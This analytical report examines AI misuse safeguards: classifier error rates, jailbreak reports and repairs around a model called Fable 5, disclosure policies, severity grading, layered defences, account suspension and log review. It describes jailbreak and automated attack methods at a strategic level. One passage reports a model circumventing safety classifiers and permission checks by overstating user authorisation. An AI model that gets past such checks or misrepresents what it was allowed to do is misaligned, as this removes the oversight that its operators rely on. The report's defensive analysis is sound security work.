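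Even a successful jailbreak does not always give an attacker something useful. AISI cautions that its tests measure whether the model complies, not whether the information is correct or a novice could use it. One attack on Anthropic's older classifiers cut Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA, a science test, from 74% to 49%, and another cut it to 32%. Cunningham and colleagues were not much reassured, because the large difference between the two attacks suggested that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's performance less.

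Public claims need the same checks. When a researcher said he had jailbroken Fable 5, SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic replied that getting past the model's refusals does not disable the classifiers, that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but it is right to count bypassed refusals separately from bypassed classifiers. Davies points out that a model can look very robust in its developer's report and still produce toxic answers that people soon post online, because the strong safeguards cover only some subjects.

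In nearly all these tests, the user is the attacker. But Anthropic caught cases in which Mythos 5.1, working inside the company, got around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks while trying to finish its task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the answers Anthropic monitored. Chrome's developers assume that the code inside the sandbox is malicious, and developers of classifiers for AI agents may need to make a similar assumption about the agents.

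### Five thousand wrongful blocks

Even with a false positive rate of 0.05%, most of the exchanges a classifier blocks can be harmless if harmful requests are rare enough. Suppose a company handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 10 are harmful, and its classifiers catch 95% of those. Each day they block 9 or 10 harmful exchanges and about 5,000 harmless ones (0.05% of 9,999,990), so only about one block in 500 is correct.

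| Harmful exchanges a day (of 10 million) | Correct blocks | Wrongful blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 5,000 | 16% |
| 100,000 | 95,000 | 4,950 | 95% |

The volumes are invented, and the 95% comes from a fixed set of jailbreaks, so determined attackers might get through more often. The 0.05% may slightly overstate the false positive rate, because Anthropic measured the share of all traffic that its system would have refused, and some of those refusals may have been correct. Even so, when misuse is rare, almost everyone a good classifier blocks is innocent.

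A single block is therefore weak grounds for suspending an account. In the first row, a company that banned people after one block would ban about 500 honest users for every dangerous one. Checking all 5,000 daily blocks by hand, at five minutes per exchange, would take more than 400 hours of work every day.

Wrongful blocks also affect some users more than others. If all 5,000 came from the 1% of traffic that deals with chemistry and biology, those users would have 5% of their exchanges wrongly blocked, a hundred times the average. The true distribution is unknown, but Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in refusals on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A company should report the false positive rate for toxicologists and security engineers as well as for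 all users.

The classifiers in the first row miss one harmful exchange every two days, or about 180 a year. These misses matter less if they are scattered, because someone who wants to make a weapon needs correct answers to many questions in a row, and a few probably won't be enough. With a universal jailbreak, one person could get most of those answers. This is why both companies concentrate on them, even though other failures are more common.

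### Paying for a wider safety margin

A classifier scores each exchange, and the company sets the threshold above which to block it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work. Anthropic's prototype, which refused 44% of traffic, shows how far a company can go in that direction when it isn't serving customers.

Fable 5 has a wider safety margin than earlier models, according to SecurityBrief UK. Anthropic's extra security takes time from people who debug code, respond to break-ins or teach security. Attackers and defenders both lose Fable's special abilities when they have to settle for Opus 4.8.

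OpenAI made a similar choice for GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model in July 2026. OpenAI says the new safeguards block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. The company admits that they create friction for harmless users, who can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. The tenfold figure does not show how much safer the system became, because the "potentially harmful" activity it counts includes ordinary work as well as attacks.

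Companies can also reduce the margin. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that they allow more work on vulnerabilities in source code. Opus 5 may therefore answer the web-server request that Fable 5 would probably block. The change seems reasonable, because Opus 5 is much worse than Mythos 5 at turning such flaws into working exploits.

A better safeguard can be both safer and less restrictive. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. In OpenAI's tests with hacking jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. However, OpenAI attributes this to new training of the core model, so the figures measure refusal training, not the classifiers.

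To tell a better classifier from a stricter one, an assessor needs to know how often it misses attacks and how often it blocks harmless requests, with both rates measured on the same system at the same threshold. If a company reports only that it blocks more attacks, it may simply have lowered the threshold.

The capabilities that the classifiers protect are becoming more valuable. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models found a way to break into a simulated company network with no deliberately planted route. AISI tested them with the cyber safeguards disabled, so the result shows what the models can do but not how well the safeguards would have held.

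### What the impossibility results rule out

Two groups have argued on theoretical grounds that some kinds of filter cannot be complete. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) considers a filter that judges the core's answers by their meaning, and its argument rests on three premises.

- The core can rewrite its answer in any reversible way that a user specifies.
- A harmful answer is still harmful after such rewriting, as long as the user can reverse it.
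- The filter sees the answer but does not know which reversals the user knows.

Under these premises, any answer that looks harmless might be a disguised harmful one, so a filter that must never let a harmful answer through has to block everything. The only alternative is to permit everything.

The premises are demanding. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that models make mistakes when they rewrite text, though access to other software can reduce these mistakes. The third premise fits the original output classifier better than an exchange classifier, which can also read the user's instructions. Glukhov and colleagues also argue against reading requests, citing a theorem that no general procedure can work out from a program's text what the program will do. Strictly, the theorem holds only for idealised computers with unlimited memory. Malware detection faces a similar difficulty in practice,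 but antivirus software can be useful without catching all malware.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, reached a related result for filters that read requests. They assume that the filter runs much faster than the core and cannot inspect the core's internal workings. They also assume that time-lock puzzles exist, which are problems that are quick to set but require a certain amount of computation to solve. It follows that for some possible models, no such filter can tell certain harmful requests from harmless ones, because the filter lacks the computing time that the model has to uncover the hidden meaning.

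A company could give the filter more computing power, but Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then keep the untrusted model rather than use the filter itself. They also prove that a filter that reads answers can be unable to judge harm even if it runs longer than the core, because the standard of harm is itself too hard for the filter to compute. This result applies to certain specially constructed models and standards of harm, so it does not show that every answer is hard to judge.

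Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way. They reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before, as in 2016, when a thief stole more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network through a flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity. That is a good reason to take the proof seriously as a warning, but the proof gives no estimate of how many hours an attacker would need against Fable or GPT-6.2.

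Probes weaken two premises of the result about requests. They read the core's activations, so they don't work only from the outside, and they use computation the core has already done. A stronger second stage also narrows the gap in computing power for the exchanges that reach it. The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to the 2026 designs, but that doesn't prove they are secure. A probe that takes a simple weighted sum of activations may miss something the core has computed, and Anthropic's second-stage classifier is still smaller than some of the models that such classifiers protect.

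## Repairing a safeguard after a jailbreak is reported

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 for almost three weeks after a report of a single jailbreak, and brought it back with a retrained classifier. The case illustrates how a safeguard can be repaired when there is no faulty line of code to correct. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in returning the model to sale.

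### Nineteen days without Fable 5

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The US government imposes export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspends them |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

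The order barred foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the order arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and applied even to the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

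The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

### How serious was the finding?

Most of what is public about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic, which says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. When Anthropic suspended the models, it had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Officials were probably worried because Anthropic had relied on safeguards when it released the model to the public, and Mythos 5, which has the same core, turned most of the Firefox crashes in one test into working exploits. They heard of a bypass within days of the launch and could not easily tell how much further it might reach.

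Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that the flaws the model found were minor and already known. The company argued that if governments recalled models over narrow jailbreaks like this one, hardly any AI company could release a new model.

Anthropic later reported that many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same exploit demonstration.

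Some outsiders also thought the government had overreacted. On his blog, software developer Willison (2026) quoted an argument that the prompts had worked because they were defensive requests, and that a model without this ability would be worse at fixing bugs. He feared that decision-makers without technical knowledge were about to ban any model that helps people secure their code.

The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that what the Amazon researchers obtained was not dangerous. It is weaker evidence that the technique was harmless, because someone else might have obtained more with it. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but doesn't describe in its announcement how hard anyone tried to extend it. The company also reports that researchers from CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, examined the old and new safeguards and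 found both extraordinarily strong, though a report by CAISI itself would be stronger evidence.

After the relaunch, Anthropic published a list of the cyber tasks that Fable's classifiers should block, and it includes developing exploits. By Anthropic's own standard, then, the safeguard failed in at least one case, even if an attacker would have gained nothing from the result. Based on the published evidence, the flaw was probably minor.

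### Retraining compared with a software patch

Anthropic says that the new classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may provide information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

Fable runs on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners control, so there was no patch gap during which attackers could target an old version of the classifier. It is less clear how long the repair took. Eighteen days passed between the order and its withdrawal, but Anthropic spent part of that time reviewing the evidence with the government. The training may have taken only a few days.

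The larger difference from a software patch is that the developer cannot confirm the repair by inspecting corrected code, because a classifier has none. Retraining changes many weights at once, so the new version may score many exchanges differently, including some unrelated to the report.

The evidence that a repaired classifier works is statistical. Suppose it misses 1% of the prompts that use a certain technique. The chance that it blocks 300 such prompts in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A developer would therefore need roughly 300 tests without a miss to claim with 95% confidence that the classifier blocks over 99% of these prompts.

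Even 300 successful tests would support the claim only for prompts like those in the test. An attacker will look for wording that the developer did not think of. A company should therefore report a second figure for new variants written by people who can test them against the repaired classifier and revise them. It should also rerun older jailbreaks, because retraining can undo earlier repairs.

The repair also made Fable less useful to some honest users. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say by how much. Yet it lists debugging and fixing simple flaws among the benign tasks that the classifiers are not meant to block. If the reported behaviour was only routine defensive work, as the company maintains, the new classifier probably added little security relative to the inconvenience it caused programmers.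 Its main benefit may have been helping to get the model back into use.

The extra refusals caused by each repair can add up. Anthropic's newest weapons classifiers refused about 0.05% of real traffic. If a classifier started at that rate and each repair added a hypothetical 0.02 percentage points, ten repairs would raise it to 0.25%, five times the original. Victor Stinner's pysandbox became useless in a similar way, after many repairs that each seemed reasonable.

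### Letting more biology through

A developer can also retrain a classifier to block less. Fable launched with almost all biology questions blocked, an extreme case of the safety margin. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests.

Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules behind the classifier and describing harmless uses in detail. It consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. Then it checked that the new version still generally reacted to harmful requests and to research that could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. Fable now answers more questions about symptoms and lab results, but still passes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Claude Opus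 5.

This weakens the comparison with pysandbox, whose restrictions mostly accumulated. A classifier can learn to distinguish two kinds of request that an earlier version treated alike, so a clumsy repair need not be permanent. However, an 85% cut is much easier to achieve when nearly everything is blocked initially.

Anthropic says the classifier got better at telling harmless requests from ambiguous ones, but readers can't confirm this from the 85% figure without knowing how many harmful requests each version missed.

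### A few examples or years of work

Google says that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it excludes them from its programme for reporting security flaws and relies on the feedback buttons in its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) disagree in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, arguing that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples.

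A developer can repair a safeguard by having a language model write many variants of a few observed jailbreaks, then training a filter on the results. Ideally, the filter learns what the variants have in common rather than the exact wording of the original reports. This approach goes back at least to experiments that Peng and colleagues published in 2024 under the name "rapid response".

If training a filter on variants of a reported jailbreak works well, that counts against the prediction that each repair will stop only the reported trick. To check, a developer could collect 20 variants of a technique, train on three and test on the other 17. If the filter blocks 16 of those 17 without blocking more harmless requests, it has probably learned something general. The test would still give little evidence of how well the finished filter would stop attackers who design new variants to get past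 it.

There is some evidence that newer models resist more of the known jailbreaks. 0DIN, which catalogues them, found that 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The suspension interrupted its tests of Fable 5, and 0DIN expected that model's count to rise, so the 30% fall from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 is the more reliable comparison.

These techniques are all known, so a developer could collect them and train against them. A lower count is reassuring about people who copy jailbreaks from the internet, but it does not show that a skilled person now needs longer to find a new one, just as Hobbs might still open a lock that resists every published picking method.

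Some jailbreaks have kept working after becoming public. Futurism reported that researchers at Ben-Gurion University had found a jailbreak that still worked on many leading models more than seven months after its discovery. The companies may simply not have tried to fix it, so this is weak evidence for Google's view that repair is inherently slow.

Google and its critics may disagree partly because they have different repairs in mind. Training a filter to recognise one family of prompts can be quick, but making the core hard to mislead is a much larger research problem that probably takes years. Anthropic's proposed severity scale allows for both, since graders may raise a jailbreak's rating if it exploits a fundamental capability and will take a long time to fix. But the need for long-term research is a poor reason to turn reports away, because a filter that blocks most copies of a dangerous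 jailbreak next week is useful even if a better solution comes later.

### Grading a jailbreak

The draft severity scale from Anthropic and its partners grew out of the Fable dispute and covers only hacking jailbreaks. Graders score each one on four axes.

| Axis | Scores low when | Scores high when |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond what existing tools offer | The model produces expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
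| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets, tasks or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted person keeps it secret | It is already public |

The total gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. Graders may raise the level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they may not lower it. If a jailbreak gives no capability gain, graders assign CJS-0 and skip the other axes.

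Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a logging program that many companies used. If a jailbreak had enabled a model to find this flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. The same behaviour today would rate CJS-0, because the flaw is public and every scanner detects it, so the attacker gains nothing.

By this rule, the Amazon finding would presumably be CJS-0 too, if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. Although this result from Anthropic's own scale is convenient for the company, the principle seems sound. A jailbreak matters because of the harm it makes possible, and an attacker who can get the same help elsewhere gains little from it.

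The first axis has weaknesses because it compares the jailbroken model with other tools. Poor safeguards at one company make a hole in another's safeguards count as less severe. If every company made this comparison, the standard could fall for all of them without anyone relaxing a safeguard.

The other weakness is that a report may show only a small part of what a technique can do. A researcher who wants to avoid causing harm might demonstrate it on a trivial flaw. If the graders score only that demonstration, they will give it a zero and never consider how broad the technique is or how easily others could find it. Before scoring, they should try the technique on the hardest tasks the model can perform.

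A jailbreak's discoverability score can also go from zero, when only its finder knows about it, to the maximum as soon as someone posts it online. A company therefore needs to grade the jailbreak again when this happens, and should not leave a repair unfinished because the first score was low.

For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using against power grids, Anthropic promises to start preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main channels for reports around the clock.

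### Who accepts reports

A company can only repair jailbreaks it knows about, and many companies make them hard to report. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these companies, 36% had no public channel for reporting security flaws, and only 18% mentioned AI-related risks in their policies. Jailbreaks were in scope in only 27% of the policies that addressed them, compared with 90% for model extraction, which means copying a model by querying it.

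Companies that build models did better. Only 8% had no reporting channel, and 48% explicitly covered AI flaws or products. Many of the other companies probably use somebody else's model and couldn't retrain it, so the 36% overstates the problem for the companies that matter most here. The later conference version, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods), classed 46 of the 264 companies as proactive about AI flaws, 115 as silent and 103 as restrictive.

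In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent the company then called xAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that its model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers before release and has personal contacts at others, yet he says that companies dispute the severity of its findings and decide alone when to act. FAR.AI might benefit from more demand for outside testing, but that hardly explains why Barton-Cooper got no personal reply.

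OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers identified as having specific routes for reporting jailbreaks. Both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks involving biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which researchers must apply to join. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic's forbids them to discuss jailbreaks "(even resolved ones)" outside the programme without the company's consent.

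Anthropic's newer channel for reporting jailbreaks that get hacking help from Fable pays nothing but is much more open. Anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement, publish the finding once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and warn other companies about it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the suspension rather than to a difference in risk. Hacking may be easier to discuss in public than biological weapons, but that would not explain why researchers who report biological weapons jailbreaks can't publish a general account after a repair.

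Secrecy makes sense while a jailbreak still works, because anyone who reads about it can use it. In ordinary software, there is also a case for secrecy for a while after the repair, since many people will not have installed it. That case is weaker for a model on a company's servers, where everyone gets the repair at once. The remaining danger is that the same jailbreak works on other companies' models, which is a reason to tell those companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that the current agreements leave it unclear whether researchers may tell them.

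Non-disclosure agreements also make safeguards harder to assess from outside. If participants can't say what they found or how long the repair took, the public record will show fewer jailbreaks than there were. Project Zero's figures let people compare repair times at Apple, Google and Microsoft, but no similar table exists for jailbreaks.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would accept reports, grade them by one standard, alert every affected company and publish repair times. It would resemble CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process, but the tool works only if the AI companies respond.

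Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* describes 2025 guidance from two British agencies, the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute. The agencies welcomed the new bounty programmes but warned that sorting and managing reports could take considerable effort, and that having a programme does not automatically make a model safer. They advised companies to look for weaknesses themselves before inviting the public to do so, to define clearly what counts as a success, and to make every report easy to track and reproduce.

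### A jailbreak marked "resolved"

In December 2026, the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr reported in *Anthropic* (2026) that a researcher had told Anthropic about two jailbreaks that worked on Claude, and that the company had marked them as resolved. The researcher says he tried one of them again with the same prompts shortly before Anthropic's stock market launch, and it worked. He also says the company did not answer his messages.

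The researcher appears to be Dave Kuszmar. AInauten summarises his article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. He found several techniques that worked on nearly all major language models, and called for companies to slow down deployment of these models.

A note that CERT/CC published in April 2025 supports part of his account. It described the same jailbreak and listed Claude among the affected products. Cullen, who wrote it, credited Kuszmar with reporting the jailbreak and said that various companies had changed their services to prevent it. If the new test is accurate, a technique that had been public for more than a year either worked again or had never stopped working.

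The complaint comes from one person and doesn't establish what went wrong. The original repair may have failed, or it may have worked on the Claude models of that time and been lost when Anthropic trained a new model, as we would expect if safeguards are like sandboxes inside the program they guard. Some of the answers Kuszmar first obtained, such as recipes for petrol bombs and methamphetamine, fall outside the weapons that Anthropic's strongest classifiers cover, so the failure may be in refusal training rather than in the classifiers that protect against the worst misuse.

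Software developers guard against this kind of relapse with regression tests, which check every new version for old flaws, as Java's maintainers did for the Security Manager. An AI company could do the same with the prompts from every report it has closed. The company would have to run each prompt many times, because a model can answer differently each time, and test both the whole system and the core alone. If Kuszmar's prompts were in such a collection, Anthropic should have noticed the problem before he did.

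## Choosing layers and monitoring

People will probably keep finding jailbreaks, so a company has to decide which safeguards to add to a good classifier. It can check who its users are, train the model to refuse, screen exchanges with a probe as well as a classifier, suspend suspicious accounts, and search its logs afterwards. These layers work from different information, which is the main reason for having more than one.

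| Layer | What it works from | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Access tiers | Who the user is and what the work is for | Checking applicants, and shutting out honest people who don't qualify |
| Refusal training | What the core understands of the request | Wrongful refusals |
| Probe | The core's activations | False alarms, especially on scientific questions |
| Classifier | The text, as a separate model reads it | Compute and wrongful blocks |
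| Account enforcement | The history of one account | Wrongful suspensions and the work of handling appeals |
| Later review | Patterns across many accounts and days | Storing private data and paying people to investigate |

### Access tiers

An access check can establish who is asking, which the text of the web-server request does not show. Anthropic says that whether exploit development and similar work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and with whose permission. It expects Fable 5 to block such work until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to "known good actors", so weak identity checks lead to stricter classifiers for everyone.

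OpenAI has relied more on tiers. In April 2026, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI was adding verification levels that unlocked more powerful abilities. At the time, only about 40 organisations had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes three levels for a later model, GPT-5.5. By default, users had standard safeguards and could review and patch code. Verified defenders had more precise safeguards and could analyse malware or check whether a reported flaw was real. GPT-5.5-Cyber, for authorised work such as exploit development, came with stronger verification and extra account controls.

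When reviewing applications to Daybreak, its current programme, OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, intended use, risk and ability to strengthen computer security more widely. Approval loosens the safeguards only for requests that use a reduced-refusals setting. Approved users turn it on for a request in OpenAI's coding app, and developers who omit it when they call GPT-6.1 Terra get the standard safeguards.

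Access tiers can restore much of the capability that safeguards take away from defenders. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that one Daybreak tier raised the model's completion rate on tasks that involve finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities to 100%. That result shows the benefit to approved users, but it doesn't measure how well the approval process keeps criminals out.

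Tiered access hurts defenders who fail the checks or have to wait. OpenAI planned to offer Astra for advanced security work only to a small group of testers at first. Tiers also make some accounts more valuable to steal. OpenAI's threat model includes compromised trusted identities and approved users who go beyond the agreed work.

Identity checks are still poor in much of the industry. *Fable 5's Double Exposure* (Willing, 2026), published after the suspension of Fable and Mythos in June, described a near-total absence of identity infrastructure around leading AI systems. Because a company's other safeguards block less of what trusted users do, it should probably watch them at least as closely as the public.

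### The layers that act during an exchange

Refusal training adds little computation to each answer, because the core writes the refusal itself. Refusals can also depend on what the company knows about an account. OpenAI trained Astra with a second, stricter boundary that the company can switch on for users it considers higher risk. For those users, Astra refuses most of the ambiguous hacking requests it would normally answer.

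The main drawback is wrongful refusals. In OpenAI's biology tests, the share of severe requests that got an unsafe answer fell from 5.7% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.2% with Astra, but the share of harmless requests that the model refused doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%. The test prompts came from a mixture of synthetic data, red-teaming and real traffic, so these are not rates for ordinary use. The trade seems a good one for dangerous biology, though the extra refusals may frustrate people with harmless requests, such as students.

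A probe takes so little compute that a company can run it on everything. In tests on recorded jailbreaks, the best probe from Cunningham and colleagues let about 1.4% of attacks succeed, almost as few as a classifier built from a small commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5. But a probe is trained on the activations of one particular model, so a company probably has to train a new probe for each new model.

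The classifier behind the probe mainly reduces false alarms. In Anthropic's trial on real traffic, only about 1 in 110 of the exchanges that the probe passed to the classifier would have ended in a refusal. Without the classifier, Anthropic would have to block far more honest users or raise the probe's threshold and miss more attacks.

These layers also require staff and can inconvenience users. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable's safeguards by moving people from other teams. OpenAI runs another monitor on Astra that looks for harmful actions by the model itself. OpenAI warns that its checks can slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to hacking.

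### Complementary layers and shared failures

Two imperfect layers are most useful together if they miss different attacks. Cunningham and colleagues tested this by combining classifiers in pairs. A pair of text classifiers did only modestly better than one. A probe paired with a text classifier did much better than either alone, and also beat the pair of text classifiers, which uses more compute.

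Cunningham and colleagues chose how much weight to give each member of a pair using the same attacks on which they then compared the pairs, which tends to inflate the results. The effect on the best pair, the probe and classifier, was probably small, because equal weights did nearly as well. That pair probably did best because the probe read activations and the classifier read text.

OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers and later review, with the stated aim of making their failures less correlated. This is sensible, but Knight and Leveson's experiment found that independently written programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent. An assessor should therefore still ask for measurements of how often these safeguards fail together.

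Layers can also fail together when someone attacks the whole system. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attack designed for layered defences succeeded 71% of the time against an open-source set of safeguards with filters on requests and answers, compared with 0% for a standard attack. A result of 0% may therefore show only that nobody has yet designed an attack for the combined layers.

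### Tries are free unless someone counts them

Three independent layers that each let through 5% of attacks would together let through 1 in 8,000. This sounds safe until the attacker tries again. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Number of tries | Chance of success at 1 in 8,000 per try | Chance of success at 1 in 80 per try |
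|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1.25% |
| 100 | 1.2% | 72% |
| 1,000 | 12% | Over 99.99% |
| 10,000 | 71% | Practically certain |

Ten thousand tries is a lot of typing but not much work for a program.

Real tries are not independent. Nearly identical prompts may all fail for the same reason, so the table can overstate the chances of someone who sends 10,000 of them. It understates the chances of someone who learns from each failure.

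A safeguard that checks each exchange separately doesn't account for how many times an attacker has already tried. One of OpenAI's tests of Astra's refusals does account for repeated attempts, using automated attackers that adapt to the model's answers. The model passes at n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This is a much better measure than the average success rate of a single attempt, and other companies could publish the same curve of pass rate against number of attempts for their complete systems.

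In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported an automated attack on leading classifiers. The attack cost a few hundred dollars because queries are cheap, but it needed hundreds of thousands of them and set off many flags. The institute advised companies to add batch-level monitoring. A company that counts flags can make such an attack more expensive.

Suppose a monitoring system flags every failed try and suspends an account after 20 flags. If each try has a 1 in 8,000 chance of success, one account gives the attacker a chance of about 0.25%. He needs about 5,500 tries, or roughly 280 accounts, for an even chance of success. The attacker now has to open hundreds of accounts without anyone noticing that they belong together, even though the classifier is no better than before.

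### Suspending accounts

A limit of 20 flags is generous to most honest users. Someone who has 100 exchanges a day, with a false positive rate of 0.05%, collects an average of 1.5 wrongful flags over 30 days and will almost never reach 20. But a toxicologist who has as many exchanges, and whose work is wrongly flagged at a hypothetical rate of 5%, would collect about five flags a day and lose her account on the fourth day.

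The company could raise the limit for everyone, but attackers would then get more tries per account. It would be better to verify the toxicologist and give her a different limit. A person could also read the conversations before the company closes an account, since reading them is probably a more reliable way to tell a safety assessment from a search for a jailbreak than counting flags.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, which deals mainly with violence, describes such a process. Trained staff review a flagged exchange along with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. If they find a serious enough breach, OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately. It may also ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones, though users can appeal.

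A company can restrict an account instead of ignoring it or closing it. OpenAI, for example, sets a stricter boundary for higher-risk users and gives its monitoring systems more context on them. A researcher placed in this group by mistake loses some of the model's help but can keep working. An attacker also keeps access but gets less from each attempt.

Bans are hard to test together with other safeguards, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, suggest testing bans separately. In the main test, testers keep their accounts, but they are told when they would have been banned and take a time penalty. A second team measures how long it takes to regain access after a ban, and that time sets the penalty. Experts then adjust for illegal methods that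 the second team could not use, such as buying stolen identities.

If the main test takes six hours, the tester would have been banned ten times, and each new account takes three hours to obtain, the total is 36 hours. If a new account takes one minute, the total is six hours and ten minutes. Two companies with the same classifier and the same rule for bans can therefore have very different protection.

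### Reviewing the logs

An attacker with many accounts can keep each one below the limit. They can also split a job into steps that each look harmless and spread them over several sessions or products. A person or program then has to compare the accounts afterwards to find the attacker. Anthropic gives extortion campaigns and state espionage as examples of misuse that becomes visible only across many requests.

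This review needs stored conversations, so Anthropic has a 30-day retention rule. Google Cloud requires customers who want to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to let it share data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. A month is long enough to connect accounts that work in parallel, but if someone spreads a project over six months, most of the record could be deleted before the project ends, because Anthropic keeps data longer only if its systems have flagged it or the law requires it.

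Anthropic tries to limit the loss of privacy. By default, none of its staff can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a log that the reviewers cannot change records every access. This is a good use of compromise recording, since the log records access without cause even when the controls fail to prevent it.

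It wasn't enough for many businesses. Some have to tell their customers about every company that holds the customers' data, and others must follow rules on who may see legal or medical material. Under the scheme that Anthropic developed with more than 100 customers, automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse and stolen credentials, and warn the customer's own staff.

This arrangement works well for stolen credentials, because the customer is the victim and has a strong reason to act. It works less well if the people misusing the model run the customer's security team, or if the team is small and nobody reads warnings over the weekend. A company that offers this arrangement should say what it will do when a customer doesn't respond to a serious warning.

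### How quickly someone has to act

Schwartau's rule, P > D + R, applies here too. The safeguards have to hold for longer (P) than it takes to detect the attack (D) and stop it (R). AISI's six hours for GPT-5.5 is a reasonable starting value for P. The other times in the table are invented.

| Case | P | D | R | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff review the logs the next day | 6 h | 24 h | 1 h | −19 h |
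| Automatic flags and prompt suspension | 6 h | 10 min | 20 min | 5 h 30 min |
| The same, against ten people who divide the work perfectly | 36 min | 10 min | 20 min | 6 min |
| Automatic flags, but the customer's team responds after 12 hours | 6 h | 10 min | 12 h | −6 h 10 min |

When review happens the next day, the attacker has a working jailbreak for most of a day before anyone stops him. The same barrier can hold if monitoring flags him within minutes and a suspension follows promptly, although a well-organised group would leave almost no margin.

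The second row also holds only if a suspension stops the attacker. Usually a suspension blocks only his account, and he keeps what he has learned. If he is back in five minutes, he continues roughly where he left off, as Hobbs did each day with the Bramah padlock. R should therefore be the time until the attacker himself can no longer continue, which a company can only estimate.

A jailbreak also doesn't cause harm by itself. In biology, OpenAI is less concerned about a single answer that gets past one layer, because it expects an attacker to need repeated help with problems at many steps. A response that comes too late to stop the first harmful answer may therefore still prevent the harm.

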